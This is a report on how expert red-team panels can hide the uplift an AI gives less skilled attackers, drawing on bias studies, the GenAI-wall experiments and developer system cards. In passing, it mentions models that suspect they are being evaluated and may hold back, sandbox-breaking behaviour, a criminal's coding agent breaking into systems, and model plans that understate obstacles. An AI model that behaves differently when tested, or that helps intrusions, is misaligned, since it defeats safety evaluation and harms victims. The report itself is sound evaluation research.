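The trial separated people who regularly developed new products from those who did so less often. When they worked alone without the AI, the two groups scored almost the same, so familiarity with the task apparently made little difference to how well people did it. People who regularly developed products gained more from the AI when working alone (0.433, versus 0.324 for the others), but this is weak evidence that experience helps people use an AI, because the split is a poor stand-in for expertise.

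### The "GenAI wall"

A second experiment included people much further from the field they were working in. In *The GenAI Wall Effect*, Vendraminelli, DosSantos and colleagues (2025) asked employees of IG Group, a large UK financial trading company, to produce investing articles for its website, which was the core work of another occupation.

The experiment described in *Gen AI Boosts Productivity, But Can't Turn Novices Into Experts* (Rand, 2026) included 12 web analysts who normally wrote the articles, 26 marketing specialists who worked in a related area, and 40 technology specialists, such as software developers and data scientists, who had no background in this kind of writing. The researchers randomly gave some participants a generative AI tool built by IG. Everyone first planned an article, choosing its structure and main points, and then wrote it.

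Harvard Business Review's *Gen AI Won't Make Your Employees Experts* (2026) reports the average grades, on a scale from 1 to 5:

| | Planning without AI | Planning with AI | Writing with AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Web analysts | 3.82 | 4.12 | 3.96 |
| Marketing specialists | 3.04 | 4.18 | 3.92 |
| Technology specialists | 3.02 | 4.05 | 3.38 |

In planning, the AI raised scores by 0.30 for the analysts, 1.14 for the marketing specialists and 1.03 for the technologists. A test that used only the analysts, who were the experts, would have found less than a third of the gain in either group of outsiders. With the AI, both groups of outsiders also outscored analysts who worked without it.

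In writing, by contrast, marketing specialists with the AI came close to the analysts, but the technologists scored about 3.4 with or without it. (Rand gives 3.42 as their score with the AI, whereas Harvard Business Review gives that as their score without it.) The researchers call this limit the GenAI wall, the point beyond which the AI can no longer meaningfully narrow the gap between insiders and outsiders. They found that the AI bridged the gap between near occupations better than between distant ones, and helped people more with planning than with carrying out the plan.

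The planning task resembles the version of the probability model in which the AI raises every weak step to *a*, because the AI brought everyone up to a similar level. The writing task is closer to the pessimistic version, though the technologists got almost nothing from the AI, even less than the biologist got in that version. A full panel may therefore hide the AI's help at some steps of a chain but not at others.

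These numbers need some caution because the experiment was small. The 12 expert analysts were split between working with and without the AI, so each of their averages probably rests on about six people. *Hitting the 'GenAI wall'* (Candelon and Bojinov, 2026) reports that outsiders' plans were statistically indistinguishable from the experts', which is partly to be expected with so few experts. The contrast between planning and writing is more convincing because it appears within the larger group of 40 technologists.

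Interviews after the experiment gave a plausible reason for the wall. The technologists treated the articles like technical documentation. Some of their edits made the AI's text worse, because they shortened it too much and cut calls to action and promotional language that they didn't see the point of. One data scientist who didn't fully understand the catchy phrases said that he had "added random stuff" to make the article sound more like marketing. Others pasted in what the AI had written. The marketing specialists had no practice in writing articles either, but they knew what a good one looked like.

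So people using an AI don't always do at least as well as the AI would alone. Bojinov told Charter, a newsletter about work, that people using AI in an area they don't understand are "just performing at the baseline of the model". That describes people who paste in the AI's answer, but those who edit it badly may do worse. The IG results don't show how common this was, because the published scores include no articles that the AI wrote alone. Vaccaro and colleagues recommend adding this AI-only condition to uplift studies.

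Scores also leave out the time the AI saved. People using it planned their articles in an average of 23 minutes instead of about 63, and wrote them in 22 instead of 87, according to Rand. A panel that succeeds equally often with and without an AI might still finish much sooner with it, so organisers who record only success could miss uplift even among experts. The time saved may also help explain the technologists' poor results. Someone who spends 22 minutes writing an article hasn't spent long checking it, and an attacker with weeks to prepare could check much more.

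The distance between occupations is a better guide to how much an AI would help than the number of fields someone knows. Computer intrusion is presumably far from biology, which suggests that the biologist would get usable plans from the AI but have trouble carrying them out. Virology and bacteriology are much closer, so an AI might have done more for Aum Shinrikyo's virologist. But growing bacteria is hands-on work, which is even further from planning than writing an article is.

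Rand reports that the researchers designed the IG experiment in 2024, and the Procter & Gamble trial took place the same year, so neither result measures current models. Candelon and Bojinov expect the wall to move as AI improves. How far it moves probably depends on how much of the work the user still has to do. The technologists had to turn the AI's suggestions into a finished article, whereas the criminal in Anthropic's extortion case had a coding agent that broke into systems and analysed the victims' finances. When an AI can complete a step by itself, the user's inability to judge the answer matters less. Attackers with gaps in their knowledge would then look more like the biologist who reached 0.20 than the one who reached 0.032, and a full panel would hide more of the help they received.

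## Can experts set aside what they know?

The easiest remedy for a panel that knows too much is to ask its members to act as if they knew less. The organisers keep the specialists they have already recruited and ask the one in computer intrusion to behave like a biologist who has never broken into a computer. Whether this works depends on the curse of knowledge, the difficulty of ignoring what one knows when judging or acting. Psychologists have studied it for half a century, though mostly by asking people to make judgements rather than to act.

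### Judging as if you didn't know

The classic experiments are in *Hindsight ≠ foresight* (Fischhoff 2003, a reprint of a 1975 paper). Students in Israel read a short passage about an obscure event, such as a war between the British and the Gurkhas of Nepal that began in 1814, and judged how likely each of four outcomes had been. Some saw only the passage. Others also read a final sentence that presented one of the outcomes, usually a false one, as what had really happened. In one group, reading that the British had won raised the average probability given to a British victory from 33.8% to 57.2%. Across all passages and outcomes, the average rise was 10.8 percentage points.

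Fischhoff's second experiment is the closest to what a red team's organisers might try. He gave 80 students an outcome and told them to answer as they would have done without knowing it. Their answers still shifted by 9.2 points, so the instruction removed only about 15% of the effect, and even that reduction could have been chance. In a third experiment, 94 students guessed the answers of other students who had not known the outcome. The guesses of those who knew an outcome shifted by 8.7 points, and looked much like the guesses students had made about themselves. Fischhoff concluded that people imagine a less informed stranger by asking what they themselves would have thought.

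Knowing the outcome also changed which facts seemed important. Students who read that the British had won gave more weight to a line about British officers learning caution after some sharp reverses. When Fischhoff told students to ignore the victory, they believed they would have seen that the line mattered anyway. Something similar could easily happen in a red team if the AI gives a long answer in which only one sentence matters. The intrusion specialist would probably notice that sentence, and would assume that any intelligent biologist would too.

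Attempts to replicate Fischhoff's work have had mixed results. FORRT's *Hindsight is not equal to foresight*, an entry in an online atlas of replications, lists two failures and one success. One of the failures, a preregistered study by Seda and colleagues in 2025, suggested that the original experiment has low replicability. The success, by Chen and colleagues in 2021, is the most relevant here because it repeated the second experiment, in which participants were told to ignore the outcome. It had 890 participants. Even in Fischhoff's own second experiment, the effect was uneven. The average shift for the Gurkha passage was only about one point, and he could suggest no reason except sampling error. I take the bias to be real, but subtracting 9 points from a red team's score would not reliably correct for it.

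### When mistakes cost money

Fischhoff's students lost nothing by being wrong, so they may not have tried very hard. In *The Curse of Knowledge in Economic Settings* (1989), Camerer, Loewenstein and Weber tested whether money, feedback or a market would eliminate the bias. They asked 51 business students to predict the 1980 earnings of eight real companies from old analysts' reports. Other students then saw the same reports with the actual earnings filled in and had to guess the first group's average prediction. This second group earned a dollar for each guess within 10% of that average.

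The paper measures the bias with a number, *w*:

informed person's guess = *w* × (the truth) + (1 − *w*) × (what uninformed people think)

If the first group predicted earnings of $3 a share on average and the true figure was $4, someone who guessed that the group had said $3.40 would have a *w* of 0.4. A *w* of 0 means the person has set the extra knowledge aside completely, and a *w* of 1 means they assume everyone shares it.

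The informed students' guesses were biased towards the truth. Telling some of them after each round what the first group had actually predicted made no clear difference, though only 13 people received this feedback and 19 did not. Both groups were paid, so the experiment shows that the bias persists when people receive small payments, but not whether they would do worse unpaid.

Markets helped more, cutting the bias by about half. Groups of nine students traded assets that paid out whatever the first group had predicted, so anyone who overestimated what the first group knew could lose money. The less biased traders seemed to know they were less biased, and they made slightly more than their share of the bids, offers and trades. A red team has no such mechanism, and the member who talks most confidently about what an outsider would know may be the worst judge of it.

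Camerer and colleagues also asked 31 students who had not seen the real earnings to guess the first group's predictions. Their guesses scattered around the actual predictions with no consistent bias, so people could predict what uninformed people thought as long as they lacked the information too.

### How much pretending would be good enough?

The same *w* can show how imperfect pretending affects a measurement of uplift. In the earlier example, the biologist has a 0.8 chance of completing the biological step and a 0.1 chance at each of the other two, and the AI raises any weak step to 0.5. Suppose the panel's intrusion and finance specialists, who each have a real chance of 0.8, play her part in those two steps. Without the AI, each specialist's chance of success is 0.1 + 0.7*w*, which ranges from 0.1 if they pretend perfectly (*w* = 0) to 0.8 if they can't pretend at all (*w* = 1).

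| *w* | Chain without AI | Chain with AI | Measured gain | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (perfect pretending) | 0.008 | 0.200 | 0.192 | 25 |
| 0.2 | 0.046 | 0.200 | 0.154 | 4.3 |
| 0.5 | 0.162 | 0.200 | 0.038 | 1.2 |
| 1 (no pretending) | 0.512 | 0.512 | 0 | 1 |

Players who hid four-fifths of their advantage would be doing very well by the standards of the experiments above. The measured ratio would still fall from 25 to 4.3, because the biologist's true baseline is so low that even a little leaked knowledge multiplies it. The absolute gain would fall by only a fifth. Once *w* passes about 0.57, the uplift disappears.

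These probabilities are invented, and nobody has measured *w* for a task like this. The table also assumes that the AI helps the players as much as it would help the biologist. If it helps them more, the results with the AI will also be too high, and the two errors may partly cancel out.

### What experts get wrong about beginners

Fischhoff's students had learned a single fact a few minutes earlier, whereas specialists have years of knowledge. *The curse of expertise* (Hinds, 1999) comes closer to the specialists' situation. In the first of its two studies, experts, intermediate users and novices predicted how long novices would take to complete a complex task. In the second, Hinds manipulated expertise experimentally, which makes it less likely that some other difference between experts and novices explains the result. In both studies, people with more expertise made worse predictions.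 They were also resistant to techniques meant to stop them underestimating the time.

Hinds suggests that people with intermediate expertise may predict novices' performance best, because they know the task but still remember what was hard about it. If that holds for red teams, a field's leading specialist is a poor choice to play a beginner in it, or even to write instructions for someone else to follow.

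Experts can also be wrong about where beginners struggle. In *Expert blind spot among preservice teachers*, Nathan and Petrosino (2003) studied 48 trainee secondary school teachers. Those with more advanced mathematical education were more likely to think that students must master equations before they can solve word problems, which does not match how students actually perform. The sample was small, and the trainees had chosen how much mathematics to study, so the training may not have caused the mistake.

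Red teams may find it harder to correct for experts misjudging where beginners struggle than for experts misjudging how much they struggle. If experts underestimated the difficulty of every step by a third, organisers could adjust the results. But no single adjustment would work if an expert pretended to struggle with a step that beginners find easy, then easily completed the step where most beginners give up. An AI that helps beginners with that second step would look useless in the exercise because the expert didn't need the help.

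Researchers disagree about what causes the bias. *The "curse of knowledge" when predicting others' knowledge* reports four experiments in which people studied trivia questions and repeatedly estimated how many novices would know the answers. Learning the answers made the estimates worse. The paper favours the explanation that learners lose useful cues to a question's difficulty, rather than that they rely too heavily on their own knowledge. If that is right, showing experts how real novices performed might help them more than urging them to set aside what they know. But organisers would need to find novices first, and could then test them directly instead of asking experts to emulate them.

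At least one finding favors experts. *Expertise and bias*, a set of course notes by Collins, describes a 2002 study by List of how people value bundles of baseball cards. Non-experts who considered the bundles in isolation valued ten cards more highly than the same ten plus three inferior ones, but they preferred the larger bundle when they saw the two side by side. Professional card dealers did not show this reversal. However, the dealers were making their own valuations, so the result doesn't show that they could have predicted or imitated the non-experts' mistake.

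### From predicting to acting

All of these experiments asked people for a judgment, such as a probability, a price or a completion time, and none asked an expert to carry out a task while playing a beginner. Applying the results to red teams is an inference, although a fairly natural one, because an intrusion specialist playing the biologist must keep predicting what she would try next, what she would believe and when she would give up. An error in any of these predictions would affect the emulation.

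Acting could be easier than predicting in one respect, because a specialist can follow simple rules, such as not using a certain program or typing only questions without technical terms. But rules cover only knowledge that people can name, and much of what specialists know is tacit. For example, in *Large Language Models Can Explain Experts Better Than Experts Themselves*, Cho, Funk and colleagues (2026) trained inexperienced mathematics tutors with one of several kinds of guidance on how to respond to a pupil's mistake. Guidance that a language model had drawn from expert teachers' actual replies brought the tutors closer to expert scores than guidance based on what expert teachers said they did.

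Much of that benefit came from how the replies were worded, and tutoring is very different from carrying out an attack. Still, teachers who can't fully describe how they respond to a pupil's mistake probably couldn't stop responding that way on request. Similarly, an intrusion specialist may be able to avoid using a named technique but unable to ignore the sense that a reply from the AI looks wrong.

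Knowledge also affects attention. *Expertise as mental set*, a paper on people's own problem solving, describes a 1980 study in which people read an account of half an inning of baseball. Those who knew little about the game remembered more of the details unrelated to it, although nobody had asked the knowledgeable readers to filter those details out. A beginner using an AI may spend hours on an irrelevant detail that an expert never notices, so an expert imitating the beginner would have to invent a distraction.

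### Copying a real group's methods

Security testers outside AI have tried for years to limit what the people playing attackers can do. In cybersecurity, the main method is adversary emulation, in which testers imitate a particular attacker. Sinha and colleagues found this lacking in AI red teaming. MITRE, a US non-profit organisation, maintains a public catalogue of techniques that investigators have seen real groups use, and it has tested security products by imitating named groups. Financial regulators have built similar exercises. Under TIBER-EU, a framework that the European Central Bank published in 2018, one team studies which attackers threaten a bank and how they work, and a red team uses this intelligence to attack the bank's live systems.

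A script based on a group's past behaviour constrains expert testers, because it can rule out a brilliant move that the group has never made. Testers can work from a record of what the group did instead of imagining what it knows. But when something happens that the record doesn't cover, they have to rely on their own judgment. A skilled tester following a mediocre group's script is also likely to make fewer mistakes than the group would.

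TIBER-EU also allows the organisers to give testers a "leg-up", such as access to a system they have failed to enter, because real attackers may have far more time. This corrects for a team with too few resources, and the NIST draft recommends a similar correction for tests of AI safeguards. Organisers have no equally simple way to correct for testers who have more skill than the attackers they are emulating.

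Emulation is even harder when testers want to measure what AI adds. It relies on a record of the attacker's behaviour, and none exists for the biologist using an unreleased model. Her past behaviour is a poor guide because the model may change how she acts, which is the reason for the test. Testers could get a reasonable baseline by copying what she did before she had the AI, but they would have to guess the rest.

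### Mock attacks on nuclear plants

The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission avoids much of this problem by assuming a knowledgeable attacker. It holds mock attacks at commercial nuclear power plants at least once every three years, with a trained force playing the intruders. The design basis threat defines the kind of attack that the plant must be able to defeat. The public version of the rule describes well-trained and dedicated attackers who know enough to identify the equipment they need to reach and who may have inside help. The commission keeps secret the more detailed limits, such as the number of attackers and their weapons.

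The players can obey limits on their numbers and equipment without pretending to be ignorant, and a supervisor can check both by counting the people and inspecting the equipment. The rule sets the attackers' knowledge at a high level, which suits a plant that has to withstand a capable group. The exercise isn't designed to estimate how much a new source of advice would help a less capable group.

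Even in mock attacks on nuclear plants, the organisers can't fully control how the players behave. In 2004, the nuclear industry chose Wackenhut, a security company that guarded about half of the plants, to supply the mock attackers. Critics pointed out that its employees might not attack their own colleagues very hard. A player who holds back is as hard to detect as one who knows too much, and orders to perform below their ability give players an excuse for both.

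### The dispute over airport screening

Airport security tests have drawn complaints because nobody settled in advance how much the testers should know. In 2015, leaked results showed that undercover testers from the US Department of Homeland Security had got banned items past airport screeners in 67 of 70 attempts. Officials at the Transportation Security Administration, which employs the screeners, had complained about such tests before. John Pistole, who ran the agency until the end of 2014, argued that the agency's own undercover testers knew the screening procedures in a way that real terrorists would not. According to press accounts, he described these testers as super terrorists.

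The complaint has some force against treating the results as a forecast. Screeners failed to catch 67 of 70 testers, but that doesn't mean they would miss 96% of terrorists, just as we can't infer from a full panel's score how the biologist would do alone. The complaint is much weaker as a defence of the screeners, because the banned items got through and a determined group could learn the procedures by observation or by recruiting an employee.

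The complaint may not have applied to the tests that caused the scandal. The department's inspector general, John Roth, told Congress that his office's testers were auditors without special knowledge or training. Auditors who inspect an airport agency presumably still know more about screening than most passengers do. But if they succeeded without expert knowledge, their results were more worrying than similar results from specialists would have been. The two sides could have avoided part of this argument by writing down who the testers were supposed to represent.

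### Limits that organisers can enforce

Organisers can limit a team's tools, time and money because they can log the software it uses, stop the clock and ask for receipts. They can also withhold information that players don't yet have, such as the layout of a building or an agency's screening rules. But they can't remove what a player already knows, or verify a promise not to use it. Gupta and colleagues followed this division when they asked participants to act out a motive and a budget but did not ask them to feign ignorance.

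Limiting the experts' time can lower their success rate to the attacker's, but it doesn't reproduce the attacker's gaps in knowledge. Suppose the organisers allow the panel so little time that each specialist's chance of finishing a step falls from 0.8 to 0.2. The panel then completes the chain with probability 0.2 × 0.2 × 0.2 = 0.008, the same as the biologist's baseline without the AI.

The panel and the biologist fail for different reasons, so the same AI will help them differently. The panel is short of time and would benefit from a model that works quickly, even if it explains nothing. The biologist may have months, but she needs a model that can explain computer intrusion or do it for her. A developer could therefore match the panel's baseline to the biologist's perfectly and still rank two models in the wrong order. Time limits are useful when the real attacker is short of time, but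 they poorly imitate a lack of knowledge.

### Could the panel simply split up?

The best reply in defence of expert panels is that most of the pretending is unnecessary. A panel for the three-field chain contains a biologist, an intrusion specialist and a financier, each an outsider in the other two fields. If the organisers ask each of them to attempt the whole chain alone, the panel provides three attackers with real gaps in expertise. The biologist, for example, no longer has to imagine being unable to break into a computer.

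Psychological research supports using experts from one field to emulate beginners in another. In Camerer and colleagues' study, uninformed students showed no consistent bias about what other uninformed people thought. Red team members working outside their field don't even have to guess, since they can behave as themselves. Collins also describes expertise as narrow, with little evidence that it rests on generally better memory, attention or speed of learning. A leading biologist should therefore be a fairly believable beginner in finance.

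The arrangement works only if the specialists have not worked through the problem together beforehand, because an hour's conversation with the intrusion specialist could teach the biologist what the AI was supposed to provide. People who often serve on red teams may also have learned a good deal from colleagues in other fields, and they are probably better than most attackers at getting answers out of a model. Three people are also far too few to measure a gain, and none of them can provide their own baseline by trying the chain first without the AI, since the first attempt would teach them something for the second. Organisers would need to recruit many more single-domain specialists instead of dividing up a panel, and have some work with the AI and others without it.

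Splitting the panel also doesn't reduce how much each expert knows about her own field. A leading biologist working alone is a reasonable stand-in for an attacker with the same training. But if the attacker of concern has only an undergraduate degree, the biologist would still have to pretend to know less biology than she does, and she would find that harder in biology than in any other field.

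## When is a panel of experts the right tester?

If a developer only wants to know whether anyone at all could cause a harm with its AI, expert panelists don't have to feign ignorance, and their knowledge is the reason to hire them. Most of the case for expert panels is based on this kind of test, and that case is weaker when people use the results to estimate uplift.

### If the strongest team fails

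If a full panel can't complete a harm chain when given the AI, several months and a large reward for success, the biologist working alone with the same AI should fail too, because she has less expertise to draw on. The panel's score should therefore be an upper bound on weaker attackers' success, so the developer doesn't have to find people who resemble them.

*An Example Safety Case for Safeguards Against Misuse* (Clymer, Weinbaum and colleagues, 2025) uses this reasoning for an imaginary developer. (A safety case is a structured argument that a system is safe enough for a particular use.) The developer is worried about novices with little or no relevant experience and less than $30,000. Its red team consists of contractors hired for their skill at defeating safeguards and members of the public who compete for rewards. The argument depends on these testers being more competent on average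 than the novices, having comparable resources and being well motivated. If they need a long time to get harmful answers, novices should need at least as long.

A panel's score can serve as an upper bound on a weaker attacker's absolute success, but not on their uplift. The weaker attacker should score lower than the panel both with the AI and without it, but either could gain more from using it. In the earlier worked example, the panel's 0.512 is a correct upper bound on the biologist's success with the AI, but we can't infer her uplift from the panel's uplift of zero.

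A panel's result does limit a weaker attacker's uplift in one way. Since no baseline can be below zero,

her uplift ≤ her success with the AI ≤ the panel's success with the AI

If a full panel with the AI succeeds only 2% of the time, the AI can add at most 2 percentage points to any weaker attacker's chance of success. This doesn't limit the relative gain, since a rise from 0.01% to 2% is a 200-fold increase. A panel is therefore most informative when it usually fails, because a panel that succeeds half the time shows only that the uplift is at most 50 points.

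If a panel succeeds half the time both with and without the AI, the developer can truthfully report that the AI adds nothing to the success rate of panels like this one. But the result would be the same whether the AI was useless or could teach anyone everything the panel knew. Those two possibilities call for very different precautions, and running more panels won't distinguish between them.

The developer could learn more by having the model attempt the task alone or with people who lack the panel's knowledge. An easier check is to have someone read the panel's conversations with the model and count the correct answers that the panel didn't need. This could show that the model is knowledgeable, but not that a beginner would have thought to ask the same questions.

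Clymer and colleagues don't try to get uplift from their red team. They calculate the expected harm twice, once without the AI assistant and once with the safeguarded version, and take the difference. Each time,

expected harm = number of attempts × harm per success × average chance of success

The average covers the amounts of time that attackers are willing to spend. Experts estimate the chance of success without the AI, and tests of the model's capabilities help them estimate the chance with it. The red team is used only to estimate how much time the safeguards add to an attack. If its members are more skilled than real novices, the safeguards look weaker than they are and the estimated harm comes out too high. A cautious developer would prefer this error to an underestimate, but Clymer and colleagues warn that overly cautious evaluations risk "crying wolf" and needlessly burdening companies.

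An expert who underestimates novices' difficulties, as Hinds's experts did, could overestimate what novices can do without the AI. The calculated uplift would then be too small, which is the more dangerous error. The upper bound protects the developer from misjudging its safeguards, but not from this error.

### When the upper bound fails

The panel has to try as hard as an attacker would. Clymer and colleagues recommend paying bonuses for success, replacing contractors who perform much worse than the rest, and hiring nobody who owns shares in the company, since a shareholder might prefer the model to pass. The panel also needs as much time as the attacker, because a panel's failure after two days is weak evidence that someone with a year would fail.

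The panel's access to the model must be at least as good as the attacker's, and the model must behave the same way for both. The second condition is getting harder to check. *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior* (Help Net Security, 2026) reports that Anthropic's Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2 expressed suspicion of being under evaluation more often than any other recent Claude model. Anthropic says this makes their behaviour in real use harder to predict. If a model holds back because it has recognised a test, the panel's failure may not put an upper bound on what an attacker could do.

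Outsiders must also have no advantage over experts. Experts may dismiss a suggestion because their field gave up on it years ago, or use the AI less because they trust their own methods. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Mythos 5.1, which reports the model's safety tests, describes an exercise in which something like this may have happened. Five biologists with PhDs, each working with a specialist in language models, had 16 hours to protect a crop from an imaginary engineered disease. Two teams had expertise in plant disease, and the other three had general microbiologists.

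The specialist teams scored slightly higher overall, but the graders couldn't reliably tell which plans came from specialists. The strongest generalist team beat one of the specialist teams on every measure and received the highest mark for innovation, so a developer that had tested only the specialists would have missed the most innovative plan. With only five teams, this could easily be luck, and the task was defensive.

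A few failures don't put a tight bound on the success rate either. If five panels attempt a chain and all fail, their true success rate could still be as high as 45% at the usual 95% confidence level. To show that it is below 1%, a developer would need about 300 attempts, all of them failures. Even a sound bound applies only to a single attempt. If each novice has at most a 0.5% chance of success, the expected number of successes among a thousand novices could still be as high as five.

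### Recognising a dangerous answer

A novice can read a dangerous answer without realising what it is. An expert is more likely to notice it, ask the next question and follow the pathway to its end. This is a strong reason for developers to use experts to find weaknesses before release. Attackers also don't have to discover a pathway themselves. Clymer and colleagues point out that after release, many more people can look for holes in the safeguards, and those who find one may share it with novices who couldn't have found it.

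Experts are also better at noticing when an answer is wrong. In Anthropic's tests of Mythos 5.1, the model's plans were optimistic and understated real obstacles until someone challenged it. Reviewers found errors of a factor of ten or more, and figures that turned out to be guesses. Users who knew how to challenge the model were more likely to catch its mistakes, while others carried them into the plan. A team of novices might have raised a false alarm by reporting that the AI had given them a complete plan, when an expert would have seen that it couldn't work.

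This is the elicitation advantage described earlier, and it has the same drawback. Anthropic's STEM Fellows, who were joining the red teaming for the first time, found that they had to use their own subject knowledge to phrase questions that drew out useful answers. People without that knowledge would presumably have got less useful answers.

Clymer and colleagues face this problem when they discuss how to score testers who already know the answers. In the most realistic version of the exercise, testers don't know the answer and lose points for submitting a wrong one, because a real novice would waste time acting on it. But testers who take part repeatedly learn the answers, and a leading specialist may know them from the start. At the other extreme, the organisers tell everyone the answer in advance, which makes it easier for testers to spot and correct the model's mistakes. This is unrealistic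 but cautious. In the example safety case, the organisers compromise by neither revealing the answer in advance nor deducting points for mistakes, but withholding the answer may make little difference for experts who already know it.

*Reality Check* (Schwartz, Chowdhury and colleagues, 2025) suggests using red teaming to identify failures and field testing to measure how common they are in regular use. A developer can't field-test an attack, but it can divide the work in a similar way by having experts look for a dangerous pathway and then using a safe substitute task to check how many less skilled people reach it.

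Experts can contribute their knowledge without playing the attacker by grading the work of less skilled participants. As graders, they can recognize significant answers, but they cover only part of the search because they see only answers to questions that participants asked. The best reason to have experts play the attacker too is so they can ask the questions that others don't.

### Thresholds for skilled attackers

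Some attackers, most obviously states, have their own experts, so testers don't need to feign ignorance to imitate them. Developers' danger thresholds partly reflect this. A model meets Anthropic's CB-1 threshold if it can significantly help people with a basic technical background, such as an undergraduate science degree, make or obtain known chemical or biological weapons and use them to cause catastrophic damage. It meets the CB-2 threshold, which concerns new weapons, if it lets a well-resourced team do work, from design through to deployment, for which the team would otherwise have to recruit one of a few world-leading specialists.

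Even for CB-2, the right panel is made up of experienced scientists who would need a world-leading specialist's help, rather than the strongest scientists available. The attacker CB-2 describes is a good team that lacks such a specialist and uses the model as a substitute. A developer that put such a specialist on the panel would supply the expertise that the model is supposed to provide.

For Mythos 5.1, Anthropic assembled specialists in chemical and biological defence, virology and biosecurity. They generally used an earlier version of the model that Anthropic had trained without safeguards, along with web search and research tools. Each expert developed a catastrophic scenario with the model and then rated the result on two scales:

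- Uplift ran from 0 to 4. A score of 0 meant nothing useful beyond textbooks or a simple web search, 3 meant help comparable to consulting a knowledgeable specialist, and 4 meant rare insights comparable to those of a world-leading expert.
- Feasibility ran from 0, for fundamental errors in several steps, to 3, for a credible plan that a motivated expert could carry out without significant changes.

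The biologists' median rating for uplift was 2, which on the scale means saving an expert meaningful time and filling gaps in adjacent fields. Two chemists thought the model comparable to a knowledgeable expert, and a third gave it 0. The experts considered the scenarios largely feasible, but none thought the model matched a world-leading expert. Anthropic concluded that the model fell short of CB-2, citing its weak original ideas, poor strategic judgement and technical calibration, and mistakes that took significant expertise to catch.

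These ratings don't measure uplift as this report uses the word. An expert who gives a 2 is comparing the model with what she thinks she could have found without it. The experts also rated the feasibility of scenarios they had helped write, so we might expect high feasibility and moderate uplift from people who already knew most of what the plan needed. The STEM Fellows received similar instructions, but their plans were only marginally feasible, with significant gaps in the protocols and operational details. The difference may show how much the experts contributed, though they may also have rated their own work generously.

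The third chemist's rating of 0 is hard to interpret, because the model may be weak or the chemist may have asked it the wrong questions. If the purpose is to find an upper bound, the highest credible rating should count more than the median, because attackers will copy whatever works best.

The scale also works poorly for attacks that span several domains. Suppose the model gave the biologist competent advice on computer intrusion and finance. A specialist in either field would find the advice ordinary and probably give it a 2 or a 3, but it might be all she lacked. The top of the scale rewards depth in one field, which suits CB-2, but breadth could matter more to an attacker who is strong in one domain and a beginner in the rest.

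For CB-1, Anthropic compared Mythos 5.1 with experts. On a virology test that included images, the model scored 0.58, while the experts who had taken the test averaged 0.221. The company said it was hard to be fully confident that the model met the CB-1 definition, but treated it as though it did. Outscoring experts shows that the model has a lot of knowledge to offer, but not how much of that knowledge an undergraduate could turn into a working attack. Anthropic assumed that an undergraduate might be able to use enough of it, so the company didn't have to settle the question before adding safeguards.

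### Large gains and weak plans

The other 2026 system cards reach the same conclusion about CB-2, with varying confidence. In June, Anthropic called its decision on Mythos 5 "a much less clear judgment" than for earlier models, and said that without safeguards the model could significantly uplift well-resourced attackers. Such uplift is compatible with the CB-2 decision, because a model can greatly help a strong team without replacing a world-leading specialist. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5.5, published in September, again reports CB-1 capabilities but not CB-2, partly because the model hadn't improved on several weaknesses seen in Mythos 5.1.

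In *Fable and Mythos 5.2*, the blogger thezvi quotes results from the November card that show high uplift but low absolute success. Teams worked on two scientific scenarios. In one, 13 of 16 participants thought finishing within 16 hours would have been impossible without the model, as did 14 of 16 in the other. Graders estimated that reproducing the submissions without it would have taken 15 working days, compared with 8.4 for Opus 5.5. If a working day is eight hours, 15 days is more than seven times the 16 hours. Yet no report had ever scored above 3 out of 10 on feasibility.

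CB-2 is mainly about absolute success, so the low feasibility figure supports Anthropic's decision not to trigger it. The time saved is the relevant figure for uplift, but it is less reliable because it rests on opinions about what would have happened without the AI. Participants who have just spent 16 hours relying on a model may underrate their own abilities, while expert graders may underestimate how long other people would need. The organisers could have checked these opinions by having a few teams work without the model.

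thezvi agrees that the model probably hasn't crossed CB-2, but complains that nobody knows what result would have changed the decision. He also doubts that this method will catch a sudden improvement in advance. The complaint is fair. An upper bound is only useful if the developer has said beforehand how high is too high, and ratings by small panels leave plenty of room to decide afterwards. MCNAIR, in an independent review of the Mythos 5.1 decision, observes that most of it depends on the model's failure to show strategic judgement, expert-level ideas and well-calibrated advice during red teaming by experts and non-experts. Change the people, and the finding might change too.

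Definitions can also change between tests. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) for August lists an updated threshold for novel weapons among the changes to the company's policy since its previous report. Comparing decisions made before and after that change therefore means checking the wording as well as the scores.

Other developers categorize attackers differently. Under OpenAI's April 2025 Preparedness Framework, a model reaches the High threshold for biology and chemistry if it meaningfully helps novices (people with a basic relevant technical background) create known threats. The definition includes a baseline for comparison, which is people using the tools available in 2021. A model reaches the Critical threshold if it enables an expert to develop a highly dangerous new threat, or if it completes the whole process without human intervention. Google DeepMind's September 2025 Frontier Safety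 Framework refers to attackers with low to medium resources and doesn't specify their education.

| Threshold | Attacker | Closest match among testers |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, CB-1 | People with a basic technical background | Science graduates without specialist training |
| Anthropic, CB-2 | A well-resourced team without a world-leading specialist | Experienced scientists, also without one |
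| OpenAI, High (2025) | Novices with a basic relevant technical background | Similar to CB-1 |
| OpenAI, Critical (2025) | An expert, or no human at all | Experts, or the AI working alone |
| Google DeepMind, CBRN (2025) | Attackers with low to medium resources | Depends on the expertise assumed |

Anthropic's second cyber threshold also involves no human attacker, according to thezvi, because it concerns a model that can conduct operations completely autonomously. Experts testing for it therefore don't have to imitate anyone. They can set the task and judge the result, but helping the model would invalidate the test.

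### What official guidance asks

The NIST draft bases the choice of testers on the purpose of the test. A developer that follows it would test safeguards with a full panel of experts and measure uplift with people who match the attacker.

The safety and security chapter of the EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI, published in July 2025, sets similar requirements for elicitation. Developers should match realistic misusers' ability to get results from the model, and should staff their evaluations with people who combine technical skill and knowledge of the relevant field. Both requirements guard mainly against testers who get too little out of a model. A full panel would easily meet them, even in a test where its knowledge hid most of what the AI could add for an attacker with narrower expertise.

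Matching expertise is also harder when the harm chain crosses domains, because the biologist's expertise varies by field. A group of science graduates would know too little biology to stand in for her, and a full panel would know too much about the other two fields. A team of people moderately good at all three fields would resemble her least, because it would have neither her strength in biology nor the gaps that the AI might fill.

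## What happened when studies varied who was on the team?

In 2024, RAND, OpenAI and Meta each published experiments that gave different kinds of testers the same sort of task. RAND varied the mix of expertise in its teams, OpenAI tested biologists and students, and Meta tested security experts and other technical staff. Much stronger models have since replaced the ones tested, so the scores are a poor guide to what AI can do now. The designs are still useful because they show which comparisons a study needs to tell whether using expert testers hides the help an AI would give to people who know less.

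### RAND's red cells

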